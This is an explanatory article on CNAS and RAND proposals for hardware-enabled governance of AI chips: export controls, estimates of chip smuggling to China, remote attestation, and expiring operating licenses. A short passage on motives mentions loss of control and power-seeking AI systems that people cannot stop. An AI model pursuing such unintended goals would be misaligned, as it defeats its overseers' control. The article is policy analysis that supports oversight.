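# CNAS proposals for on-chip governance of AI accelerators

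## AI chips, export controls and the CNAS reports

On-chip governance is the use of security features in computer chips, or in hardware attached to them, to check or enforce rules about who may own the most powerful AI chips, where those chips may go, and how large a model someone may train on them without reporting it. The term comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Later papers mostly use the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" (HEMs) for the same thing.

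### AI accelerators and who makes them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for training and running AI models. Most of the arithmetic involved is multiplying large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of these multiplications at once. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's data-center graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100 and the later Blackwell series. Gaming cards share much of their design with these chips, so export rules written for AI have sometimes covered consumer products too.

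Developers make a model through a training run, a computation that gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers using large quantities of data. The largest models require far more computation than one chip can do. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order, since revoked, that required US developers to report any training run above 10^26 arithmetic operations. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training, so a single chip at full speed would take about 3,000 years to reach the threshold. A hundred thousand of them would take twelve days in theory and several weeks in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

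Each chip in such a cluster handles part of the model or the data, and at every step the chips must exchange results before any of them can continue. A developer therefore needs a large number of chips and very fast links between them, so a regulator can limit the number of chips, the speed of the links, or both.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) attributes recent advances in AI largely to the growth of computing resources for training. If this is right, a government that controls accelerators has some control over who can build advanced models. That control is imperfect because algorithms improve, so developers need less hardware over time to reach a given capability, a problem that CNAS itself raises.

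Three American companies, Nvidia, AMD and Intel, design most of the AI accelerators sold outside China. They outsource much of the manufacturing, mainly to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC depends on Dutch and Japanese equipment, and the accelerators need high-speed memory that comes largely from South Korea. In China, Huawei designs the Ascend series of accelerators, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces some of them.

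*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes the United States and a few democratic allies as dominant in advanced chips but warns that their advantage could erode. The CNAS report builds on that concentration, arguing that if only a few allied countries need to agree, they can ensure that every cutting-edge AI chip has the same security features when it is made. The argument weakens as Chinese production grows, because American rules cannot put those features into chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes.

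### The US export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the country's export controls on commercial goods with military uses. The seller of a controlled item must apply for a license to ship it. BIS often announces in advance whether it will review applications under a "presumption of approval", which means it is likely to grant the license, or a "presumption of denial", which means it is likely to refuse.

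In October 2022 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on China that covered chipmaking equipment, specific fabrication plants and AI chips above fixed performance thresholds. The ban on AI chips also applied to chips made in other countries using American technology, software or equipment (CNAS 2023), a category that includes almost every advanced chip.

In October 2023, BIS tightened the rules. Exporters now needed permission to ship certain consumer GPUs, and the license requirement spread to dozens more countries that officials suspected of diverting chips to China. Diversion means moving an exported chip to a place or user that its export terms do not allow. BIS set a presumption of approval for most of the added countries and a presumption of denial for countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

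In a request for comment in the same rule, BIS asked for proposals for hardware that could "limit training of large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern". ("Dual-use" means useful for both civilian and military purposes, and a foundation model is a large general-purpose model.) BIS added that chips with such hardware could then be exempt from the control categories in question. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) treats this as a sign that the government might reward safer chips with easier access to foreign markets, though the request did not commit BIS to anything.

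In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to advanced high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators need. By January 2025 some form of restriction on AI chips applied to all but 18 countries, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that in April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales to China of even the H20, a processor Nvidia had designed to fit within the American limits, and three months later assured Nvidia that shipments could resume. *AI Chip Smuggling*, by the British research institute BISI, refers to further relaxations in December 2025.

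Export control policy changed direction again in 2026. On May 31, BIS confirmed that companies need a license to sell top AI chips to any firm whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the firm is located elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an 18-month gap in enforcement during which Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses. Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap.

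The rule now in force dates from November 2026. BIS filed it on November 16 as an "interim final rule", a form that let the agency skip the usual period of notice and comment, and it took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, gives the outline:

- A license requirement now applies to advanced chips for data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The location of the data center makes no difference.
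- Earlier license requirements return for three groups of countries, one of which consists of the arms-embargoed countries.
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil join the list. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt, provided the seller reports the transaction.
- Chip factories and packaging firms have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from a designer without US approval falls outside the controls.

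BIS (2026) explained the rule as a response to remote computing, in which a customer rents time on chips in a third country without taking possession of them. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Secretary cited a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion for the five added countries. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get their licenses.

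To make the rule work, BIS relies on data centers, foundries and exporters, which must carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including on who owns those customers directly or indirectly. Even a seller who does this honestly gets no information from the chip after it ships. The CNAS proposals aim to fill that gap.

### The papers and their authors

CNAS (2024) published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, on January 8, 2024, in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another policy research group. The report proposes two main functions for AI chips. The first is verification, which lets a chip's user make claims about its use that someone else can check. The second is an operating license, a renewable signed permission without which the chip stops or slows. The report also sketches a design for both, centered on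 a small security processor in every high-performance data-center AI chip.

Ten days later the RAND Corporation, a much larger research institute with long ties to the US military, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, an 81-page working paper by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues. The full title, which Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* reproduces along with the abstract, refers to technical solutions "to exempt items" from export classifications 3A090 and 4A090. Those classifications cover advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, so the paper responds to the invitation BIS had issued three months before. Kulp and colleagues examined two ways to limit the use of a chip: offline licensing, which is close to CNAS's operating license, and "fixed set", which caps the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed. They also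 analyzed who might attack such mechanisms, how they might do it, and how to protect against them.

In December 2024, CNAS published *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a working paper by Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri. It condenses the January report, adopts the term HEM (crediting RAND) and adds recommendations for policymakers. It is also more cautious about engineering than the January report. It warns that some of the mechanisms it favors may prove ineffective or counterproductive, and it calls for research into several designs without strongly advocating any one of them. DALHAP Investments Ltd funded the work through RAND, and Burga worked on it during an IAPS fellowship.

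*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) focuses on enforcement. This working paper, published in June 2025, updates one the same authors wrote for CNAS in October 2023. It is mainly about the scale of smuggling, which Grunewald and Fist estimate at a median of around 140,000 chips in 2024, but one of its six recommendations is that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, also deals with location checks on exported chips. The paper is another collaboration between CNAS and IAPS, where Erich Grunewald works. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a large program on AI risk, funded it. The paper describes CNAS's AI Safety and Stability Project, which covers catastrophic AI failures and the governance of computing power as well as military AI.

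CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy and says it does not lobby. Its publications represent only their authors' views, so "the CNAS proposals" means what six people have proposed in those publications. Fist is an author of all three papers from 2024 and 2025.

These researchers are connected in other ways too. Kulp and his RAND co-author Lennart Heim commented on the December 2024 paper, as did Aarne, Grunewald and Aidan O'Gara, and O'Gara and Kulp co-wrote a paper on HEMs in 2025. They know the subject well, but their agreement that something is feasible is weaker evidence than agreement among researchers who had worked independently.

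### Security features already in use

CNAS stresses that most of what it proposes already exists in commercial products. Its examples are the iPhone, Google's data centers and online games, which each rely on somewhat different security engineering.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. An attacker who can replace it can make the chip do almost anything, so manufacturers sign it. The manufacturer computes a short fingerprint of the firmware file, then uses a secret number, the private signing key, to turn that fingerprint into a signature. The chip holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. At power-on, a small program fixed permanently in the chip recomputes the fingerprint and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If even one character of the file has changed, the two do not match and the firmware does not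 load.

On an iPhone, a separate security processor called the Secure Enclave helps ensure that only legitimate firmware and operating systems run. The same checks keep unauthorized applications off the phone and make a stolen phone less useful. Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs also verify their firmware and have rollback protection, which prevents users from reinstalling an older signed version with a known flaw.

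The manufacturer can also give each chip a different private key, stored where, by design, no software can read it. The chip can then sign messages, and anyone with the corresponding public key can tell which chip signed them. The key must stay secret because anyone who extracts it can forge messages that appear to come from the chip, which security engineers call spoofing.

Remote attestation combines software fingerprints with digital signatures to show whether a distant machine is running approved software. A company's server sends the machine a random number. The chip takes fingerprints of the software it has loaded, attaches the random number, and signs the whole with its private key. The server checks the signature to confirm that the answer came from that chip, then compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions. The random number prevents anyone from recording a good answer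 and replaying it later. Google uses remote attestation to verify that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers.

Some video games do something similar on home computers. The developer Riot Games requires players on Windows 11 to have a Trusted Platform Module, a small security device that stores keys and records the software the computer started with. Cheating programs often work by loading before the game's defenses, and a trustworthy record of the start-up makes that harder to hide.

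A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor that protects data while it is being processed. The rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrator, cannot read or alter the code and data inside. Cloud customers want this because they must otherwise trust the computer's owner with their data, and Nvidia built TEEs into the H100 and the Blackwell series for that market. TEEs are useful for the CNAS proposals because they can report a fact about a computation, such as its size, without revealing the data or the model. What they report is believable because the machine's owner cannot change it.

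These examples support the CNAS case unevenly. Google owns the machines it checks and has every reason to prevent tampering. Most iPhone owners benefit from the protection on their phones. The game player is the closest match for on-chip governance, because the person who has the hardware may be the one trying to defeat the check. Security engineers call anyone who tries to get around a mechanism an adversary, whether a state, a smuggler or an ordinary company avoiding a rule. A government with a laboratory and a warehouse of smuggled H100s is a more capable adversary than a teenager with a cheating program, because it could open up the chips. Nvidia's documentation for the H100's generation of GPUs excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats its TEE is meant to withstand.

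## Why CNAS wants controls in the chip: export enforcement and AI safety

CNAS gives two reasons for building controls into AI chips. US export rules are hard to enforce and affect many harmless buyers, and governments may one day need a trustworthy way to check how companies and countries train powerful models. CNAS makes both arguments in its 2024 papers, but only the export argument in its June 2025 paper on smuggling.

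### The export argument

Fist, Burga and Chilukuri set out the export argument most fully in the December 2024 CNAS paper. It has six steps:

1. After a chip leaves the United States, neither the seller nor BIS can reliably tell who has it or what it is doing.
2. Smugglers can hide behind shell companies, which are cheap and quick to set up.
3. Officials therefore apply the rules to whole countries, whoever the buyer is.
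4. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a dangerous model takes less hardware each year, and the rules must cover more and more products to have the same effect.
5. Broad rules cost American companies sales and encourage foreign buyers to look for other suppliers.
6. A chip that could prove where it is, or how someone is using it, would let the government restrict only the risky cases.

### What sellers and BIS can see

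Sellers know little about where their chips are, partly because Nvidia mostly sells to server makers, which sell to AI labs and cloud providers, sometimes through several layers of distributors. Grunewald and Fist add that the law gives companies an incentive to learn as little as they can about where their chips end up. Exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations, and BIS is reportedly reluctant to use the civil penalties that require no proof of knowledge. BIS has few resources to track the chips itself, with six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia and an enforcement budget of about $55 million in 2024.

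Some of this ignorance is avoidable. Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, reported that US officials had pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers. Nvidia is also able to count the chips a customer holds. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and that Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Grunewald and Fist accept that ordinary measures would help. They want sellers to investigate buyers more thoroughly, and they drafted a rule requiring owners to notify BIS when more than 100 controlled items move or change hands abroad within three months.

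Smugglers can stage inspections, and hiring more inspectors would not fix that. The technology news site The Information reported the best-known example in 2024. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address, then rented space in a local data center and installed the chips there in case Nvidia came to inspect them. Some weeks later the chips went to China.

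US prosecutors allege that the compliance team at the server maker Supermicro counted 2,107 servers in August 2025 that were in fact dummies, and that the real ones had already gone to China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). They also allege that a broker and others used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers just before a Commerce Department inspection. Both deceptions would be much harder if each chip signed messages with its own secret key, because a dummy would have no key and swapping stickers would not change the key in a real chip. These cases support CNAS's approach better than the figures on BIS's staffing do, since a larger staff could still have mistaken the dummies for real servers.

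The claim about shell companies is also well supported. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri write that a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, while investigators can take years to expose one. In a Tampa case, the supposed buyer of Nvidia GPUs was Janford Realtor, a real-estate firm that had never completed a real-estate deal. Smugglers may not even need a foreign front company. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) covers a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies based in the US, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

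### How many chips reach China

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the number from press reports and court cases. Grunewald and Fist used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, works out the total, and repeats the process many times to get a spread of possible totals. They modeled two routes into China for 2024:

- **Small resellers.** Between 38 and 150 vendors each sell 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The number of vendors comes from a press report of about 70 sellers openly advertising banned chips, and from the authors' own searches of Chinese marketplaces.
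- **Cloud companies acting as fronts.** Between one and ten companies each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send 40 to 99 percent of them to China.

They gave a 75 percent chance that smugglers relied on small resellers alone, a 20 percent chance that they used both routes, and a 5 percent chance that the whole framework was wrong. These weights produced the median of around 140,000 chips, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Most of that median comes from the resellers. The geometric midpoints of their ranges are about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month per vendor, or nearly 120,000 chips a year in total.

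The weakest input to Grunewald and Fist's smuggling estimate is the sales figure, which rests on a few large deals reported in the press and has an upper limit almost sixty times its lower one. They acknowledge that some online listings are probably fake, and that they focused on how smuggling could succeed rather than how it could fail. Elsewhere in the paper they write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, but their model supports only their weaker claim that the total more likely than not exceeded 100,000. They estimate that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a median of 10 percent.

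*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a newer estimate of smuggling, through the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, a unit in which a chip faster than an H100 counts as more than one. That is roughly a third of China's AI computing power. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip smuggling. For the first, it listed chips that indictments and journalists describe as diverted or missing, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that authorities and reporters detect between 10 and 80 percent. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of vendors by sales per vendor, much as Grunewald and Fist had done, and got about 700,000.

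Two cases account for roughly nine-tenths of the chips on Epoch AI's list. The larger is the Supermicro prosecution, which concerns $2.5 billion of servers and contributes about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million of those servers in China, though it alleges that most of the front company's orders went there. The other case is Megaspeed, at about 111,000 H100-equivalents, and the evidence is that Nvidia found fewer chips than the company had imported. Other prosecutions on the list are far smaller. The Hao Global case involved 1,776 H100s, according to a plea deal, and the Janford case involved 400 older A100s.

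Since Epoch AI published in April 2026, EconoTimes has reported that the broker in the Supermicro case, Willy Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts under an agreement dated November 12, and that Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant. New cases keep appearing, including the arrest of a technology company owner in California, covered in Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

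Epoch AI's estimate of 169,000 chips for 2024 alone is close to CNAS's, but the two are not fully independent, because Epoch AI took its vendor numbers for that year from Grunewald and Fist, who also commented on its draft. The indictments are better evidence because they don't depend on the CNAS model. They leave the total very uncertain, but even the low end of Epoch AI's range is far too large to dismiss as small-scale smuggling.

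### Whether the controls must be broad

The rule that BIS issued in November 2026 only partly fits the claim about whole countries. Its license requirement for Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries fits, but its control on data centers that serve Chinese companies depends on the customer rather than the country. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold for that control is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 H100s reach that threshold. The control requires no new chip features, but it applies only if the seller has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, so a chip that could report on its use would make the control easier to enforce.

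The US government has also withdrawn controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. Between those dates, the Commerce Department drafted and then dropped another worldwide scheme (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). A former official told Freifeld (2026) that the draft's withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration.

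CNAS's logic about what controls would have to cover to keep working is sound. If algorithms improve while the limit on hardware stays the same, a developer just under the limit can train a more capable model each year. A limit inside the chip has the same problem, but CNAS sees an advantage in it because an exporter could adjust it after the sale, whereas a new export rule does not affect a chip already in a foreign data center.

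The evidence that broad controls harm American firms is mixed. Knight's *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (2024) reports that Nvidia had lost orders worth billions of dollars from China by January 2024. But Grunewald and Fist, in their CNAS paper, point to the company's net income of $30 billion in fiscal 2024. They argue that domestic demand is strong enough for Nvidia to redirect sales from risky buyers in Asia to American customers. If they are right, the 2024 papers overstate the cost, at least while chips are scarce. Broad rules can even help some American companies. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warns of higher costs for Thai data centers and says US cloud firms, which are exempt from the license requirement, may gain an advantage.

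Chinese developers had barely begun to switch to other suppliers by early 2025. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China for which the hardware was known, only two were trained on Chinese chips. Smuggling also suggests that buyers still preferred American products. The Chinese government has since restricted imports of Nvidia's H20, after the United States allowed sales to resume. That complicates CNAS's case, because an American rule with fewer side effects would not stop Beijing from favoring Huawei.

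The last step of the argument, that better chips would lead to narrower rules, depends on the government, which promised nothing in its 2023 invitation. It also depends on what can be verified through the chip. A chip in a Malaysian data center could pass every location check while a company in Beijing rents it over the internet, so location verification would help against smuggling but do little about remote access.

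### The safety argument

In their January 2024 CNAS report, Aarne, Fist and Withers start from the problem of verifying what companies report about their AI training. A government that requires companies to disclose their largest training runs normally has to take each company's word for the size of a run. If the chips had a trusted execution environment, the company could prove the size. The authors suggest that the same hardware might later help prove which dataset a developer used. This would matter for models trained on biological sequences, because the Biden administration had set a separate reporting threshold for them.

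They would extend this kind of proof to agreements between countries. Fist, speaking to Knight, compared on-chip mechanisms to the seismometers that detect underground nuclear explosions. A treaty can ban tests above a certain number of kilotons because other countries can measure the blast, and governments could similarly agree to limit training runs if they could measure them. Fist also imagined a rule allowing companies to deploy a model only after it scored well enough on a safety evaluation.

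CNAS wants the hardware in place before anyone has agreed on such rules. The January report estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of technical work to make the features secure enough, and nobody can add secure hardware to chips already in use. With the features in place, a government could respond to a sudden danger through a software update instead of waiting for a new generation of chips. But buyers have to accept a control before anyone has decided what it will be for, which adds to the distrust that foreign buyers already feel.

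### What became of Executive Order 14110

The reporting rule CNAS had in mind came from Biden's Executive Order 14110, which set US developers a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and called for cloud companies to report runs of that size by foreign customers. In September 2024, BIS proposed a regulation to implement the developers' reporting requirement. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), companies would have had to report every quarter on models above the threshold and on clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s.

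In December 2024, Fist, Burga and Chilukuri still listed help with the order's reporting requirements among the benefits of HEMs. President Trump revoked the order 40 days later, on January 20, 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). The revocation removed the only US reporting requirement to which the 2024 papers had tied the safety argument.

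Federal oversight of AI models later returned through a Trump executive order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The resulting framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models it covered. The government can assess a finished model without counting the computation used to train it, so the new system gives chipmakers less reason than the Biden order did to build that counting into their chips.

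### Which dangers CNAS has in mind

Both 2024 papers open with the threat of "irresponsible actors" using AI to launch cyberattacks, design biological weapons and conduct mass surveillance. The December paper adds that frontier models acquire new capabilities unpredictably, which makes it difficult to ensure they are safe, and that wide access could destabilize international relations. In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist wrote almost entirely about keeping advanced AI from China.

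Many AI safety researchers also worry about loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and people cannot stop it. Neither the summary of the January report nor the opening argument of the December paper uses this danger to argue for on-chip controls. The remark about unpredictable capabilities comes closest, but it leads into a discussion of models spreading to "illicit actors". Knight's article does say "AI luminaries" worry that AI might "prove unruly and dangerous", but that wording is the journalist's own.

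Other work on chip controls does make the connection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in each chip, each of which would check for permission to run. One reason it gives is that a lab might find its usual methods producing power-seeking systems able to develop bioweapons. The purpose of the controls affects their design, because a location check may catch a smuggler but does nothing about a dangerous system that an American company is training legally in the United States.

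### Where the two aims conflict

The United States can enforce export rules by itself. It can require Nvidia, AMD and Intel to add a feature to their chips, and foreign buyers who want the chips have to accept it. The feature has to show little more than a chip's location to help stop smuggling. An international agreement to limit dangerous training would need much more, including a measure of how each country uses its large clusters. The measurements would have to cover American companies too, and China would have to trust the American figures as much as the United States trusted the Chinese ones.

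Rival governments would find chips harder to trust than the seismometers Fist compares them to. Each country can build and read its own seismometers, but a chip's report depends on a secret key from its maker, which outside China is usually an American company. A rival government could reasonably suspect that the United States had kept a way to falsify the reports or switch off the chips.

Export controls also work against a future agreement more directly. The better the United States keeps its chips out of China, the more of China's computing power will come from Huawei chips, which on-chip verification would not cover. China could agree to put equivalent features in its own chips, but it might be reluctant to do so at the request of a country that had spent years trying to deny it chips.

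The case for combining the aims is mostly practical. Both aims need chips that can hold a secret key, prove which software they are running and resist tampering, so work on one helps the other. Chipmakers have no commercial reason to prepare for a treaty that does not exist, but they might invest in the same security features to keep their access to foreign markets. The January report therefore puts export enforcement first and international agreements later. Aarne has continued to work on the later stage. In August 2024, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" for AI chips in *Interim Report* and justified them by the need for international governance. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* that the technology would have its most distinctive advantages in international governance.

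A skeptic may suspect that safety is a cover for trade policy. Trade motives certainly exist in the wider debate over "trusted" chips. CSIS's *Trusted Chips*, from another Washington think tank, notes that some policymakers have proposed trusted semiconductors as a trade remedy, a measure to protect domestic producers. The export proposals also continued after Executive Order 14110, the main American safety rule behind them, was revoked, which lends the suspicion some support.

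This is not a very convincing account of CNAS's motives, though. The authors say openly that they want to protect the American chip industry, and several of their proposals would let Nvidia sell to more buyers in exchange for safer chips. Aarne's later papers and Open Philanthropy's funding make it at least as plausible that people worried about AI risk saw export controls as the quickest way to get the hardware built.

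## The security module and the operating license

The CNAS design is meant to make an exported chip stop working if its owner breaks the terms of sale. The chip runs only while it has a current operating license, which the owner has to keep renewing. A shutdown order sent over the internet would not be enough, because a smuggler can keep the chip disconnected.

### From power-on to the first calculation

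In the January 2024 CNAS report, Aarne, Fist and Withers call the security processor at the center of their design a security module. A chip with such a module would start up roughly like this:

1. The module checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware.
2. It checks that the firmware is current, and rejects older versions even if their signatures are genuine.
3. If the chip is one that needs an operating license, the module looks for a valid, unexpired license for that particular chip.
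4. If every check succeeds, the chip starts. Otherwise the module blocks it from operating.

Chipmakers commonly use a counter made of tiny fuses to block old firmware. Each release carries a version number. After an owner installs a release that fixes a security flaw, the chip blows another fuse and then rejects any release numbered below the count of blown fuses. Nobody can restore a blown fuse, so the count only goes up.

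The counter identifies firmware versions that are too old, but a disconnected chip cannot detect that the manufacturer has published a newer one. The license can provide that information. The issuer could withhold a new license until the chip sends a signed attestation that it has the latest firmware.

Chipmakers could build the module from an existing design. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, publishes Caliptra, a design for a "root of trust", the component on which a chip's other security checks depend. According to its specification, Caliptra cannot measurably slow a chip because it works only during start-up and updates. But an operating license also requires tracking the remaining allowance while the chip runs.

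### Why updates have to be compulsory

Location checks, bandwidth limits and metering all depend partly on firmware, and firmware has bugs. People normally install security patches because the bugs put them at risk, but the owner of a restricted chip may prefer to keep a bug. If a firmware release undercounts operations, for example, an owner trying to avoid a limit has good reason not to update.

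Rollback protection does not solve this problem, because a chip that never receives the fix can keep running the flawed release indefinitely (Petrie, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, 2024). With an expiring license, the flawed chip stops working when the license runs out, and the issuer can demand the patch before renewing it. In the December 2024 CNAS paper, Fist, Burga and Chilukuri list forced updates as one of the two policy objectives of licensing, because these updates make the other mechanisms more robust.

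If a bug lets the owner skip the license check, the owner can't be forced to install a fix, because the chip no longer needs its license renewed. The January report's promise that users would have "no choice but to update" therefore holds for a bug in the location check but not for this kind. Rohlf (2024), a security researcher's critique of the CNAS and RAND designs, warns that patching will be harder than for ordinary software when an adversary has the hardware, and that the mechanism must be "near perfect" to have long-term value. This is a good reason to put the license check in a small, separate module, where engineers have less code to get right.

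### How the chip and the issuer exchange a license

O’Gara and colleagues divide offline licensing, RAND's version of the scheme, into a license that permits a certain amount of work, a meter that tracks the work, and a throttling action that stops or slows the chip when the license runs out. One form of the exchange uses a fresh random number, called a nonce, for every license:

1. The chip generates a nonce and keeps a copy.
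2. The owner sends the nonce and the chip's identity number to the issuer.
3. If the issuer approves, it writes a license containing the nonce, the identity number and the amount of use allowed, and signs it with a private key.
4. The chip checks the signature with the issuer's public key, compares the nonce and the identity number with its own, and adds the permitted amount to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops or slows until it receives another license.

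The signature prevents owners from writing their own licenses. The identity number prevents them from using one license on multiple chips, and the nonce prevents them from using it twice on the same chip. The exchange does not need a live connection, so an owner could carry requests and replies in and out of a disconnected data center on a memory stick.

Petrie's 2024 design uses serial numbers instead of nonces where the hardware permits. The chip stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any license whose number isn't higher. An owner can then keep several licenses in reserve, which helps if a renewal is late but also lets an owner who expects a refusal stockpile licenses beforehand. To limit stockpiling, Petrie suggests that the regulator ask for attested proof that a chip has used its earlier licenses before issuing more.

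The January report leaves open whether the chipmaker or a regulator should issue licenses. Petrie would have a regulator decide, because a chipmaker might worry about bad publicity from turning customers away. The chipmaker's servers could still distribute the approved licenses.

Whoever decides whether to grant a license needs evidence about who has the chip. Otherwise, a smuggler can keep the shell company that bought the chips and continue applying for licenses in its name. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri therefore recommend combining licensing with a form of verification, such as a location check. *The Closing Window* (2026) fully combines the two by proposing that new chips should have to attest securely to their location to function.

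### Time, operations and clock cycles

The December paper allows for licenses that last for a set time and licenses that cover a set amount of work. Suppose a license permits 3 × 10^21 operations, and the chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's top speed. The license lasts

3 × 10^21 ÷ (4 × 10^14 per second) = 7.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 87 days.

If the chip is busy only half the time, the same license lasts about 174 days. A time-based license for 87 days would expire on the same date no matter how much the chip was used.

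| What uses up the license | What the chip needs | How an owner might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | A secure clock that runs even when the chip is off | Stop the clock or set it back |
| Operations | A secure counter for each relevant kind of arithmetic | Find useful work that the counters miss |
| Clock cycles | A secure count of the chip's internal ticks | Interfere with the count |

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can track them and they are a close proxy for time in use. A chip may also have several internal clocks, which it could compare to detect tampering. Petrie's example license allows 10^15 cycles. Accelerators typically run at one to two billion cycles a second, so this license would cover about six to twelve days of use.

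The length of a license probably matters more than the unit it is measured in. A smuggler who gets a chip with a fresh 87-day license has nearly three months of full use. Shorter licenses reduce that time but require more renewals. A license for a quantity of work also doesn't control what the work is. Around 33,000 chips, each with the license in the example, could together perform 10^26 operations before any of them needed renewal, which is enough for a training run at the reporting threshold in Biden's revoked order.

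When a license expires, CNAS's security module blocks the chip. RAND's version instead cuts the chip to 1 percent of its performance, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so a thousand smuggled H100s would do the work of ten. O'Gara and colleagues add that a throttle could restrict only one function, such as memory transfers. A slow chip is nearly useless for training a large model, but it may still let an honest owner save data and look for the fault.

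### What chipmakers already sell

Nvidia's H100 already has much of the necessary hardware. Its firmware verification and rollback protection cover most of what the first two start-up checks require. Petrie quotes a product brief in which Nvidia says a separate device, the CEC, handles both tasks. The CEC also lets Nvidia revoke compromised signing keys. Ansari, drawing on RAND's work, adds that each H100 has keys fused into it at manufacture and can produce attestation reports.

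The H100 also counts operations and data transfers. These counters are not ready for licensing, because Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware interfaces can access them. The largest missing piece is the license check, with a secure link to a mechanism that stops the chip.

Software vendors routinely issue licenses to offline machines. NVIDIA does this for its vGPU product, which lets several virtual computers share a GPU. An administrator can install the license from a local file, without a network connection. The license covers only the vGPU software, so it does not lock the GPU.

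The December paper cites IBM's Capacity on Demand and Intel On Demand as examples of licenses that unlock hardware. IBM sells servers with spare capacity that customers can pay to activate. Intel On Demand let customers buy licenses for extra functions in chips they already had. Documentation in Intel's published code repository describes an attestation service that could verify a chip's license state and its usage meter. Intel's commercial product therefore combined a license, a meter and a remote check, which is most of what RAND's scheme requires.

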